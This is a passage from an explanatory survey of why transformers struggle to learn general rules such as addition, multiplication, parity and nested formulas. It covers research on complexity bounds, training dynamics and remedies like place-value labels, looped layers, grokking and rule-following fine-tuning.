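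In COGS, 18 of the 21 kinds of test involve new words rather than new structures, so a network could score 86% without handling any new structure. A score of 81% is therefore little evidence of how well a network handles new structures, but it does show that many of the failures with new words were not an unavoidable result of the training examples. The similarity account did not predict which changes would work, although a defender could argue that the changes altered which sentences the network treated as similar.

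The notation of the answers is another possible cause. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that three incidental details of COGS's notation strongly affect networks' scores, and argues that a test of meaning should not depend on them. In COGS, each variable is numbered by a word's position in the sentence, so longer sentences require higher numbers. Kim and Linzen had already checked whether this explained the failures on deeper nesting, and found that only 0.5% of the wrong formulas were correct apart from the numbers.

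Training on grammar can also help a model handle new structures. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024), researchers first trained T5 to rearrange sentences according to their grammatical structure. In two versions of the experiment, this raised its accuracy on SLOG by 8 and 14 percentage points for clauses nested at least five deep.

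### Learning to combine new words

In 2023, Lake and Baroni returned to the problem with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks in which words such as "jump" changed meaning from one task to the next, so memorising earlier meanings didn't help. The transformer had to work out the meanings from a few examples in each task and apply them in new combinations.

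The transformer then made almost no errors on the "jump" commands in SCAN or on new words in COGS, so its earlier failures there did not come from a basic inability of transformers to use a new word in a familiar structure. The method still failed on SCAN's longer commands and on the new structures in COGS. During training, the transformer had practised using words with new meanings, but not producing longer answers or building unfamiliar structures.

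## Why does training find shortcuts when an algorithm would fit the data?

When a transformer fails to learn a rule, as in the tests on SCAN and COGS, there may be no weights that would let it carry out the algorithm, or suitable weights may exist but training does not find them.

### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Theorists study what a network could compute, whatever its weights, by comparing it with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the tasks that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. As the input gets longer, these circuits can get wider, within limits, but not deeper.

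*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, as long as the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For d layers, the circuit has a depth of

3 + (9 + 2a)d,

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds up a list of numbers. The length of the input does not appear in the formula. A single forward pass therefore cannot solve any task outside TC⁰ for inputs of every length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended this bound to much higher precision than real computers use. At the other extreme, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that a transformer whose precision does not grow at all cannot even count over long inputs, because it cannot represent an average over all positions accurately enough.

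Addition is in TC⁰, even though column addition looks sequential. Whether a column receives a carry depends only on which columns to its right add up to 10 or more and which add up to 9, as in the procedure that Quirke and colleagues found in small models. A circuit can check this for all columns at once, with the same depth for a thousand digits as for five. The circuit bound therefore does not support Yuan and colleagues' claim that constant-depth transformers cannot compute multi-digit addition.

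Evaluating arbitrary Boolean formulas is probably outside TC⁰. Formulas can nest brackets to any depth, and the number of steps the known parallel methods need grows with the logarithm of the formula's length. This places the task in a class called NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as complexity theorists generally conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate formulas of every length in one forward pass. Such a transformer could still evaluate all formulas up to some limited length.

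Multiplication, parity and matching several types of bracket are also in TC⁰. The bound therefore explains few of the failures described so far, most of which occurred on these tasks or on short inputs.

### Parallel algorithms for automata

A transformer can sometimes replace a long series of steps with a few layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues studied this for automata in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). An automaton has a fixed set of states and reads symbols one at a time, and each new state depends only on the previous state and the current symbol. The automaton for parity has two states, odd and even, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. The carry in addition is similar, because each column sets it to 0, sets it to 1, or leaves it unchanged.

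Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. Such a shortcut is a parallel algorithm that gives the same answers as the automaton, whereas a shortcut in the usual sense only fits the training distribution.

One such parallel algorithm works for every automaton. Each symbol acts as a rule that gives the next state for each current state, and the rules for two neighbouring symbols combine into a single rule of the same kind. In parity, for example, "11" has the same effect as "00" because the two switches cancel out. A network can combine symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes only seven rounds for 100 symbols.

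A transformer can simulate many automata with a constant number of layers. For parity, attention can average the bits to find how many are 1s, and a feed-forward layer can then determine whether that number is odd or even. Liu and colleagues proved that constant depth is enough for a large class of automata, called solvable. Their proof uses a theorem that these automata can be broken into counters and memory units. One automaton outside this class tracks the order of five objects as they change places. Constant-depth transformers can't simulate it at every input length unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

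To see whether training finds such solutions, the researchers trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on random strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings. The models had seen at most a million strings, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they can't have memorised the answers. But training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes rose and then fell.

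The trained models were also less general than the algorithms in the proofs. In training, 1s and 0s were equally common. When the researchers changed the share of 1s, accuracy on parity fell, and the errors depended on how many 1s a string contained. The number of 1s in a random 100-bit string is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd gets almost no training examples with a count of 80. This method is correct, but the network had learned the second step only for counts in its training data.

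The transformers' accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time, had perfect accuracy in both tests, so such strings contain enough evidence for a network to learn the general rule. Transformers matched the LSTMs only when they wrote down each state in turn and their attention favoured recent tokens.

### Weights that exist but training does not find

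Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass, including TC⁰ and Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory. Each theory classifies tasks as easy or hard. They trained four-layer transformers on 19 types of task, using up to 65,536 examples, and counted a task as easy if at least one of five runs scored 90% or more on the largest inputs. Scores were scaled so that 0% is chance for most tasks.

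Across all seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones were. This is partly because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard. TC⁰ was particularly bad at predicting success. It predicted that 17 of the tasks would be easy, but the transformers learned only 8 of those. An "easy" prediction often means only that someone has designed suitable weights by hand or that nobody has ruled them out, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

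Binary addition, for example, is in TC⁰, but the transformers learned it only for short numbers. With longer numbers, accuracy improved with more data and varied widely between runs, which suggests that the difficulty was in learning the weights.

Parity gives even clearer evidence. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a table with 256 entries would have fitted the data perfectly. Yet after training on 65,536 examples, the five runs scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on the training examples themselves. A lack of data can't explain this, and neither can a preference for memorising over generalising, because the networks did neither. The remaining explanation is that training did not find weights that fit the data. But these runs were short, at 2,048 updates, and Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to learn parity on strings of similar length, so the result depends on how the network is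 trained.

Liu and colleagues' transformers learned parity on strings of 100 bits, probably because they received the correct parity after every bit, whereas Altabaa and colleagues scored only the final answer. The parity of one or two bits is easy to learn, and a network may be able to build on it to learn the parity of longer strings. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues hid some of the states of the automaton that tracks five objects. Transformers could fail to learn it when too few states were visible, while LSTMs learned it every time.

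Altabaa and colleagues saw a similar effect on a simple search task. The network received a list of arrows between points and had to determine whether a particular arrow was on it. It failed when training scored only the final answer. When every arrow on the list had its own label, the network learned the task at all but one of the sizes tested. But the researchers also moved the question from after the list to before it, so the extra labels may not account for the whole improvement.

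### The leading digit comes first

Training may find other solutions before it reaches the algorithm. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues tracked what transformers with 10.6 million parameters learned while being trained to add four random numbers from 0 to 999, as in 349+102+382+907=1740, with one token per digit.

The researchers trained some models to write the answer normally and others to write it backwards, as 0471. Writing it backwards should make column addition easier, because each digit then depends only on its own column and a carry the model has just worked out. But in both formats, the models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the ones. The models that wrote the answer backwards also took longer to learn.

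This order was the same with other random starting weights, with the digits of the input numbers reversed, and with two other arrangements of the answer's digits. A transformer that could read the text so far in both directions also began with the higher digits, but it later became more accurate on the ones than on the tens.

Midway through training, the models' wrong answers were also close to the right ones. The errors formed a bell curve around zero, and as training continued, their size shrank from hundreds to about 20 at most. In a blog post, Yiqiao Zhong, one of the researchers, compares this to an approximation method that first finds the rough size of the answer and then refines it.

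### Why correlations might set the order

The researchers' explanation is that, during training, a model first learns the clues that are easiest to detect. They measured clues by mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is the numerator of Dziri and colleagues' relative information gain. If the first number begins with 9, the total is more likely to exceed 2,000, so the hundreds digit of one number gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer. But the ones digit of one number gives no information about the ones digit of the answer, because the other three numbers are random and all ten digits remain equally likely.

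That changes if the carry is known. Suppose the four ones digits produce no carry. If one of them is 9, the others must be 0 and the answer must end in 9. Zhao and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Let aᵢ be a digit of one of the numbers, eᵢ the answer's digit in the same column, and cᵢ₋₁ the carry out of that column. Then

I(aᵢ; eᵢ) = 0 but I(aᵢ; eᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) > 0.

Once a model has learned to predict the thousands digit, that digit gives it information about the carry out of the hundreds column, which helps it predict the hundreds digit, and so on down to the ones.

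During training, the models' predictions began to depend on these clues around the time the errors on the corresponding digits fell. This fits the explanation, but the measurements do not show whether the models represented carries internally.

Mutual information with a single digit also doesn't measure the information that several digits give together. The four ones digits together determine the last digit of the answer, although any three of them give no information about it. The task is like parity with ten possible values instead of two. The correlation account and the sensitivity theory therefore both predict that a transformer will find the last digit hard to learn.

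When a number of up to 40 digits is multiplied by a single digit, the last digit of the product depends on only two input digits, so either one gives a clue by itself. Models trained on this task learned the last digit early, while also working down from the leading digit.

To test whether the lower digits depend on the leading one, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models wrote the answer backwards, so this digit came last, and the other three could be calculated without it. Yet after hundreds of thousands of training steps, the models still got each of those three digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing. The models also failed when the researchers kept the correct thousands digit but left it out of the training score, so the failure does not require noise from the random digits.

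Other versions of this experiment show that the digits do not always depend on each other in such a strict chain. The models still learned the ones digit after the researchers randomised the tens digit, which removed their main clue to the carry between the two columns. When models wrote the answer normally, randomising the hundreds digit made them about five times slower to learn the lower digits, but they still learned them.

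The order of learning is also weak evidence of the final method. Someone could learn the steps of a correct procedure in an unusual order and still learn all of it. After full training, the models were still at least 95% accurate on unusual sums such as 999+999. These experiments do not establish Zhong's conclusion that transformers learn rules only if they train on carefully designed reasoning data.

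### Mixed-up numbers and longer word problems

Learning several skills at once can cause models to make unusual errors. The same study trained models to sort four numbers of three or four digits each. The models learned to order the first, second, third and fourth digits largely in parallel, and sometimes combined parts of different numbers. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, a model might write 6582 and 6689, neither of which was in the input.

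Such errors occurred in 6.63% of cases where the second and last digits implied opposite orders, as in 6589 and 6682, and in 3.61% of cases where both implied the same order. A model that sorted each column of digits separately would make this kind of mistake. The models chose their output partly at random, which may have raised both rates but doesn't explain the difference.

Larger models, with 20 million and 100 million parameters, also learned addition starting with the leading digit, as did Pythia-1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Two kinds of scratchpad that split the numbers into hundreds, tens and ones changed how learning progressed, but the models still did not clearly learn from the ones digit upward.

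Zhao and colleagues then looked for similar failures in ten open language models. They took 50 school word problems that involve adding several amounts and lengthened them by up to six clauses. In one, a man sells DVDs to a series of customers, and each added clause describes another group of buyers. All ten models became less accurate as the problems grew longer, and they often left out an amount or counted one twice.

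This is weak evidence of the same mechanism. A longer problem gives any solver more chances to make a mistake, and losing track of an amount is only loosely similar to mixing the digits of two numbers. The models were also small (at most 9 billion parameters) and are now outdated.

### Multiplication without the middle digits

The models eventually learned every digit when adding numbers, but with multiplication, training can stop making progress. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, using about 81,000 examples with all numbers written backwards. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers, even on problems from its training data. A 12-layer model did no better.

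The middle digits were the problem. Let a₀ and b₀ be the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on. Long multiplication computes a running total for each position k,

tₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁,

where the sum covers all pairs with i + j = k, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous position. The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. The last digit of the answer needs only one product, a₀b₀. The fourth from the right depends on ten products, which involve all eight input digits.

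The model quickly learned the last two digits and the first one, then the third from the right, but never learned the four in between. When the researchers changed individual input digits, the model's predictions for the middle of the answer did not change as they should have. The model had settled into a state where it did not use some of the information it needed.

Two changes to training solved this. In one, called implicit chain of thought, the model first learned from examples with written steps, and the researchers removed a few more steps on each pass through the data. By the end, the model gave only the final answer and got every test problem right. In its first layer, each attention head combined a digit from one number with a digit from the other and stored the result. The second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer.

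The other change kept the ordinary examples but also trained the model to predict the running total tₖ at each position of the answer, which raised its accuracy to 99%. Both successful models had two layers, like the one that failed, so the failed model was large enough to multiply. Ordinary fine-tuning can sometimes work too. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% that way.

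*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the distant connections come from writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This shows how much the layout matters, but it doesn't explain why training fails to find the connections in ordinary text, because choosing the grid already builds part of the algorithm into the task.

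### Depth, smoothness, training objective and data

Limited depth is a poor explanation for these failures, since two layers were enough for multiplication and twelve did not help. But depth may matter indirectly, because a network with few layers can't process a long string one symbol at a time and has to use a parallel method such as counting. Such methods can involve quantities, like the number of 1s, that vary far more than the two states of the parity automaton, and the network needs training examples that cover that range. That would explain why LSTMs did so much better on unusual strings.

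Yuan and colleagues emphasise smoothness. The correct answer to a sum changes abruptly wherever a column reaches 10, and a network that learns by small adjustments tends to blur such boundaries. This fits the early learning of leading digits and the narrowing errors in addition. It fits multiplication less well, because the last digit of a product also changes abruptly as the inputs change, yet the models learned it among the first. That digit depends on only two input digits, which makes it easier to learn. How many digits a network must combine before it gets any useful clue seems to matter more than whether nearby numbers have nearby answers.

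The models that failed to learn multiplication were trained without information about the intermediate results. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the usual method of training, which makes small adjustments to the model so that it predicts each next token better. But implicit chain of thought, which supplies the missing information, also trains the model to predict the next token, and it worked. This kind of information also helped in the arrow task, and it probably explains why Liu and colleagues' models learned parity. Predicting several tokens can even be an advantage, because learning the leading digit of a sum helped the models learn the others.

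A shortcut can also survive training because it rarely causes mistakes on the training data. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to sort random numbers from 0 to 9,999, it sorted new examples of the same kind perfectly. But it was only about 70% accurate on the last digits of numbers that shared their first three, and less than 10% accurate on sets with one number of each length, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Both kinds of example are rare among random numbers. Once a model gets nearly all its training examples right, further training does little to push it towards a more general rule.

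This can't be what happened with eight-bit parity or four-digit multiplication, because the models kept making mistakes on their training data that the correct algorithm would have removed. In these tasks, using one more bit or one more product may not improve the answer until the model also uses several others, so training by small adjustments may not reach the algorithm. Bai and colleagues' failed multiplication model was no better after 60 passes through the data than after 13.

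## What makes a transformer learn the rule?

Bai and colleagues got a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers by changing its training, but they tested it on numbers of the same length. Solving problems outside the range of the training data, such as longer sums or more deeply nested formulas, is stronger evidence that a transformer has learned a rule. Researchers have achieved this by changing the problem format, the network design, the training time and the prompt.

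### Writing the answer backwards

A transformer can work out each digit of a sum from its own column and the previous carry if the answer is written in reverse, so that the answer to 128+367 is written as 594 instead of 495. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared the two formats by training a small model from scratch on sums of up to three digits, with an even mix of sums that had zero to three carries. With 10,000 examples in the usual format, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%. With reversed answers, the model added perfectly after about 2,500 examples.

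Writing the answer backwards does not always make a model learn from the ones digit upward. In *Shattered Compositionality*, models that added four numbers at once still learned the higher digits first when they wrote the answer this way.

Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the training data. When they left out 500 numbers, about half of those possible, the model with reversed answers still correctly answered the sums that contained them. Leaving a digit out of one column did more harm. When no training number had a 5 in the ones place, the model correctly answered only 66% of the sums with a 5 there, even though it had seen 5s in the other columns. When the missing 5 was in the tens place, it got 94% right. Like the GPT-2 model that added 42+43 but not 47+48, it applied only part of what it had learned in one column to the others.

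Numbers of lengths not seen in training were a bigger problem. A model trained on one-digit and three-digit sums with reversed answers could not add two-digit numbers, and one trained on sums of up to seven digits in the usual format failed at eight. Detailed scratchpads did not solve this. A model trained on them with numbers of up to three digits tended to drop a digit from four-digit numbers. Even when it was given every correct step for 8465+3541 and only had to copy out the result, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of positions rather than adding digits.

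### Labelling digits by place value

A transformer usually receives each token's position in the text, such as ninth. But the ninth token may be a ones digit in one sum and a hundreds digit in another. In 2024, two groups independently gave digits with the same place value the same position label. In 653+49=702, the 3, 9 and 2 share one label, and the 5, 4 and 0 share another.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) called their labels Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. Their models, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits written backwards, reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. In *Position Coupling*, by Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), models trained on sums of up to 30 digits were more than 95% accurate on sums of up to 200 digits, and training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums. Both groups started the numbering at a random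 point during training, so that short sums also trained the labels needed for long ones. The models still cannot handle numbers that need labels beyond the highest one used in training.

A random 200-digit sum does not closely resemble any 30-digit sum as a whole, so the models cannot be copying from similar sums. But each column of the long sum is like columns in the training data, and the labels let the models treat it the same way.

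Cho and colleagues also proved that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is the length of its vectors and the brackets mean rounding down. With vectors of length 37, that is 1,022 digits. In their design, one head finds the two digits to add, and the other works out whether there is a carry from the previous column. To do this, it looks at that column's two digits and at the answer digit the model has already written there. In 653+49, the tens digits add up to 9, which would produce a carry only if one came in. The model has already written 0 in that column, so one must have come in and another must go out.

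The attention heads of a trained one-layer model attended to almost exactly the positions that column addition uses. The model therefore collects the information this method needs, although attention patterns alone do not show what it does with that information. Models with six layers did slightly worse on long sums than those with one to five. A suspected reason is that larger networks have more room to learn shortcuts.

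The labels help only with the structure they describe. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers had up to 30 digits, models with Abacus embeddings reached 69% accuracy, compared with 55% for a general-purpose position scheme. When the lists had up to 30 numbers instead, Abacus embeddings reached only 10%, compared with 21%. When both the numbers and the lists were longer, no version got more than 5% right.

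These hand-designed labels give the models part of the algorithm. In every sum, they mark which digits belong in the same column, which a child learning column addition has to learn.

### Short programs for transformers

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks a transformer will solve on inputs longer than those it was trained on. They used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers do. A RASP-L program can change every token at once, or let each position collect information from earlier positions that meet some condition. It cannot contain loops. It can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

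The researchers conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on that data. Copying a list, for example, is easier when no token repeats. In "a c d b", a model that has just written "c" can find "c" in the input and copy the token after it. If tokens repeat, "c" may appear in several places, and the model has to calculate the right position. Transformers trained on lists of up to 40 different tokens copied lists of 50 perfectly, but they failed on longer lists when tokens repeated. They also generalised well on counting, sorting and finding the most common token, all of which have short programs, but not on parity or ordinary addition, for which the researchers had found no short program.

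The conjecture also suggests how to make a task easier. Zhou and colleagues put matching letters in front of digits with the same place value, so that 54+37 became a5b4+a3b7, and wrote the answer in reverse. Most models trained on sums of slightly more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. With the answer in the usual order, which requires a much longer program, models failed unless the researchers added many long chains of carries to the training data. For parity, they had the model write the running parity after each 1. After training on strings of up to 40 bits, all their models solved 50-bit strings.

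In another experiment, a transformer had to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a model could ignore them, much as Marcus's network ignored a last digit that was always 0. The transformer still got every test example right when one of those five bits was 0. The correct rule was also the simplest solution for the network, because attention can search the whole input for a 0 in one step, and limiting the search to the first 15 bits would take extra work.

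The conjecture is hard to test strictly because there is no practical way to find the shortest program for most tasks, so a short program may exist even if researchers have not found one. The conjecture also does not predict how far beyond its training range a model will succeed. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights is likely to mix many computations and may not find the right one. Zhou and colleagues use RASP-L to predict results and do not claim that trained models contain the programs.

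### Repeating the same layer

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times, so it can take more steps on larger problems without more weights. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extended the RASP-L approach to programs that repeat. Its models handled long inputs better than the alternatives it tested when the number of repetitions depended on problem size.

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, achieved perfect results on much larger problems with a single repeated layer. Their model for Boolean formulas has only 280 parameters. Given ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), it works as follows:

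1. It keeps a running total of open brackets, which gives the depth at every position. The deepest parts are (1 or 0) and (not 0).
2. Attention collects the symbols in each of these parts separately.
3. A feed-forward layer looks up their values, which are both 1.
4. The model replaces each part with its value and leaves the rest unchanged, so the formula becomes (1 and 1).

A second pass through the same layer gives 1. The model stops when no brackets remain, so a formula with d levels of nesting takes d passes. The researchers first set the weights by hand and proved that this version evaluates every properly bracketed formula correctly.

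They then trained the model from random weights on formulas with one or two levels of nesting. It solved all the test formulas, which had 3 to 30 levels and up to 7,441 tokens. The same design was also perfect on arithmetic modulo 10, where only the last digit of the result counts, and on ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations such as finding the largest or middle number in a list. The ListOps problems had up to 41,389 tokens. Across the three tasks, 28 of 30 training runs found an exact solution.

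Repetition alone did not produce this result. The researchers gave the same training to standard looped transformers with three kinds of position encoding, and even told them how many passes to make. The table shows the range of their scores:

| Task | Chance | Two levels | Three levels | Ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas | 50% | 98–100% | 50–61% | 12–48% |
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 10% | 73–100% | 10–23% | 0–5% |
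| ListOps | 10% | 97–100% | 37–43% | 7–12% |

For arithmetic and ListOps, only one in five runs learned the training problems well enough to include, so these scores come from very few models. But none of the standard models that learned them came close to the new design on deeper problems.

The new design has much of the algorithm built in. It always computes a running total, works on the deepest parts first, keeps those parts separate and stops when the brackets are gone. During training, the model has to learn which symbols raise or lower the total, which symbols to combine and what each operation does. It also needs brackets around every operation, and it ignores the order of the symbols inside them, so it could not tell 5−3 from 3−5. According to the researchers, it does not directly support long addition with carries.

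### Training for much longer

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a standard eight-layer transformer, with no special labels or loops, long after it had fitted its data. One task was to combine two facts, such as working out when Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The facts were random links between 2,000 invented entities, with 20 facts about each.

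The training data contained every fact by itself and, for 95% of the facts, many questions that combined two of them. The test questions used new combinations of these facts and combinations of the remaining 5%, which had appeared in training only by themselves.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of facts from the first group. When training continued for about 50 times as long, it became almost perfect on these combinations. It never learned to combine the facts in the second group, even after 2 million steps.

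In a second task, the model had to compare two entities, such as deciding which of two people was older. This time, after long training, the model also succeeded on facts it had seen only individually. In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' values and only compared these entities with others. The model still got 99.3% of comparisons between these entities right, and had inferred most of the missing values.

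The researchers found a likely reason for the difference by changing the vectors inside the model. To combine two facts, the model has to find Michelle before it can look up her year of birth. It looks up the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers. These layers have different weights, so the upper ones need their own copy of any fact they use. Training doesn't push the model to store a copy there unless the fact appears as the second step of a training question. To compare two ages, the model can look up both in the lower layers at the same time, so one copy of each fact is enough. When the researchers made layers share weights, the model got better at combining facts it had seen only on their own.

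They also explain why the model eventually stops memorising. Suppose there are A facts and φ times as many training questions that combine them. Memorising everything means storing

(1 + φ)A

items, while the two-step method needs at most 2A, one copy of each fact in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. With φ = 7.2, as in the main experiment, that is 8.2A compared with 2A. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the more economical method, and increasing the penalty made the change happen sooner. So did raising φ, whereas adding more entities at the same φ had little effect. With φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, so very long training is not always necessary.

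*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) concludes that a model can improve late in training without learning a general method, or learn the method without a late improvement. In its experiments with transformers that share weights between layers, models followed the same two-step path on familiar kinds of questions before and after grokking. These models had a different design from those of Wang and colleagues, so the results do not show that Wang and colleagues misinterpreted their own models. However, they do make a late jump in accuracy weak evidence of a general method.

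### Giving the model the rule

In all these experiments, the network had to work out the rule from examples. After scratchpads failed to remove the holes in GPT-2's addition, Hu and colleagues tried stating the rule directly. In rule-following fine-tuning, each prompt contains a short program for column addition along with the sum to solve. The model learns to copy out the lines it is using, apply them and write down the new value of each variable. For 59+13, it takes 9 and 3 from the ends of the two numbers, adds them to get 12, records 2, carries 1 and returns to the start of the loop.

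After fine-tuning on sums of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after training on scratchpads. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the same lengths, was more than 95% accurate on 12-digit sums after only 100 examples. It did worse with scratchpads than when it learned to answer directly, possibly because 100 examples were too few to change its usual way of adding. Its scratchpad results improved considerably with 5,000 examples.

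The remaining errors were mostly slips in basic operations. The models chose the right line of the program at every step, but when they had to remove the last digit from a list, for example, they sometimes removed two. Slips became more common as the numbers got longer. If they had been equally likely in every column, Llama-2-7B's score would correspond to about one slip per 100 columns, and GPT-3.5's to fewer than one per 230. These slips differ from GPT-2's failures in addition, where the model was almost always wrong on certain sums.

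The result shows that these models can follow a rule on longer inputs than those in their training data. Every prompt included the program, so the result doesn't show that the models can discover a rule themselves. The method also differs from ordinary scratchpad training because the model receives the rule and writes more detailed steps.

### Using one operation everywhere

In most of the successful cases, the model could reuse what it had learned in one place wherever else it was needed. Labels for place value let a model treat the 150th column like the third. The looped model of Ito and colleagues applies one layer at every level of nesting, and rule-following fine-tuning repeats the same lines of code for every column. The model that Wang and colleagues trained to compare facts looked them all up in the same layers. It failed to combine facts when doing so required a second copy of them,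 which training had not pushed it to store.

Chang and colleagues identified this kind of reuse as one way to go beyond substituting familiar fragments. The most direct evidence that it matters here is that sharing weights between layers helped a model combine facts. But the standard looped transformers also reused their weights and still failed on deeper formulas. A model must also find the right inputs each time it applies the operation, and in many of these experiments the researchers supplied that information through position labels or built-in bracket counting.

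Most of these methods are hard to use in general pretraining. Labels for place value work because people know which digits belong together, but nobody can supply such labels for every kind of structure in ordinary text. McLeish and colleagues showed that their labels can be combined with position schemes that language models use, but they did not test the combination on language. Reversed answers can also conflict with what a model has already learned. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the largest of their GPT-3 models on 1,000 examples, reversing the answers raised its accuracy on addition from 34% to 81% but lowered it on subtraction from 85% to 66%.

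Rule-following is more promising in this respect because it needs no change to the network and seems to benefit from ordinary pretraining. GPT-3.5 learned it from 100 examples, while Llama-2-7B needed at least 150,000. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with two other models and suggest that models learn a general ability to follow rules from varied training text. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiments support a similar idea on a small scale, since practice on many short tasks taught a transformer to use new words in familiar structures. However, stronger language models also differ from weaker ones in size and in the amount of arithmetic in their training data, so comparing them does not show that practice at following rules made the difference.

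## Do models that write out their reasoning still depend on familiar examples?

The models that followed a written program for addition succeeded partly because they wrote out every step. Reasoning models, which companies have released since 2024, are language models that do something similar without a program in the prompt. They write a long chain of thought before answering, and often try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which makes a chain of thought more probable if it leads to a correct answer.

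### What written steps make possible

Writing out steps lets a model do more sequential computation than its fixed number of layers allows in a single forward pass. It also breaks a problem like 47×48 into short, familiar operations such as 7×8, and the model can reread a result and correct it.

In principle, a transformer with suitable weights can run any computer program by writing out its steps. In earlier proofs of this, the transformer imitated a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, and could need about t² tokens for a program of t steps. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to roughly t(log t)². For a million-step program, that is about 400 million tokens instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. In the paper's main design, the transformer writes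 down each change to memory as an address and a value, and reads an address by finding the most recent entry for it. The proofs require either a network that gets slightly wider as inputs get longer or a change to the standard architecture.

Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied what a transformer can learn from short chains of thought and then continue correctly in longer ones. For an idealised learner with standard position encodings and a fixed set of tokens, they proved that written steps guarantee success on much longer problems only for tasks in TC⁰, the class of problems to which a single forward pass is already limited. Evaluating arbitrary Boolean formulas is probably outside TC⁰, so a model trained on short formulas should eventually fail on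 long ones even if it writes out its steps.

Transformers have trouble copying text that contains repetitions and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. The design by Li, Svete and colleagues depends on the second operation. A transformer may therefore be able to represent a procedure efficiently but not learn a version that works on longer inputs.

Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. They give every position its own label, called a signpost, which the model can use to refer to it. They also have the model record changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0, and the chain of thought contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The model can determine that the variable is now 1 by counting the changes, without finding the latest one. With both remedies and an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can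 learn to run any program on inputs longer than those in training.

The researchers trained small transformers on lengths up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. For parity, ordinary written steps failed on the longer strings, while recording changes worked up to twice the training length. For tracking the order of five objects, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved the results further. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models evaluate longer Boolean formulas. Signposts mark where a model can find its inputs, as place-value labels do in addition.

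### Word problems with new numbers

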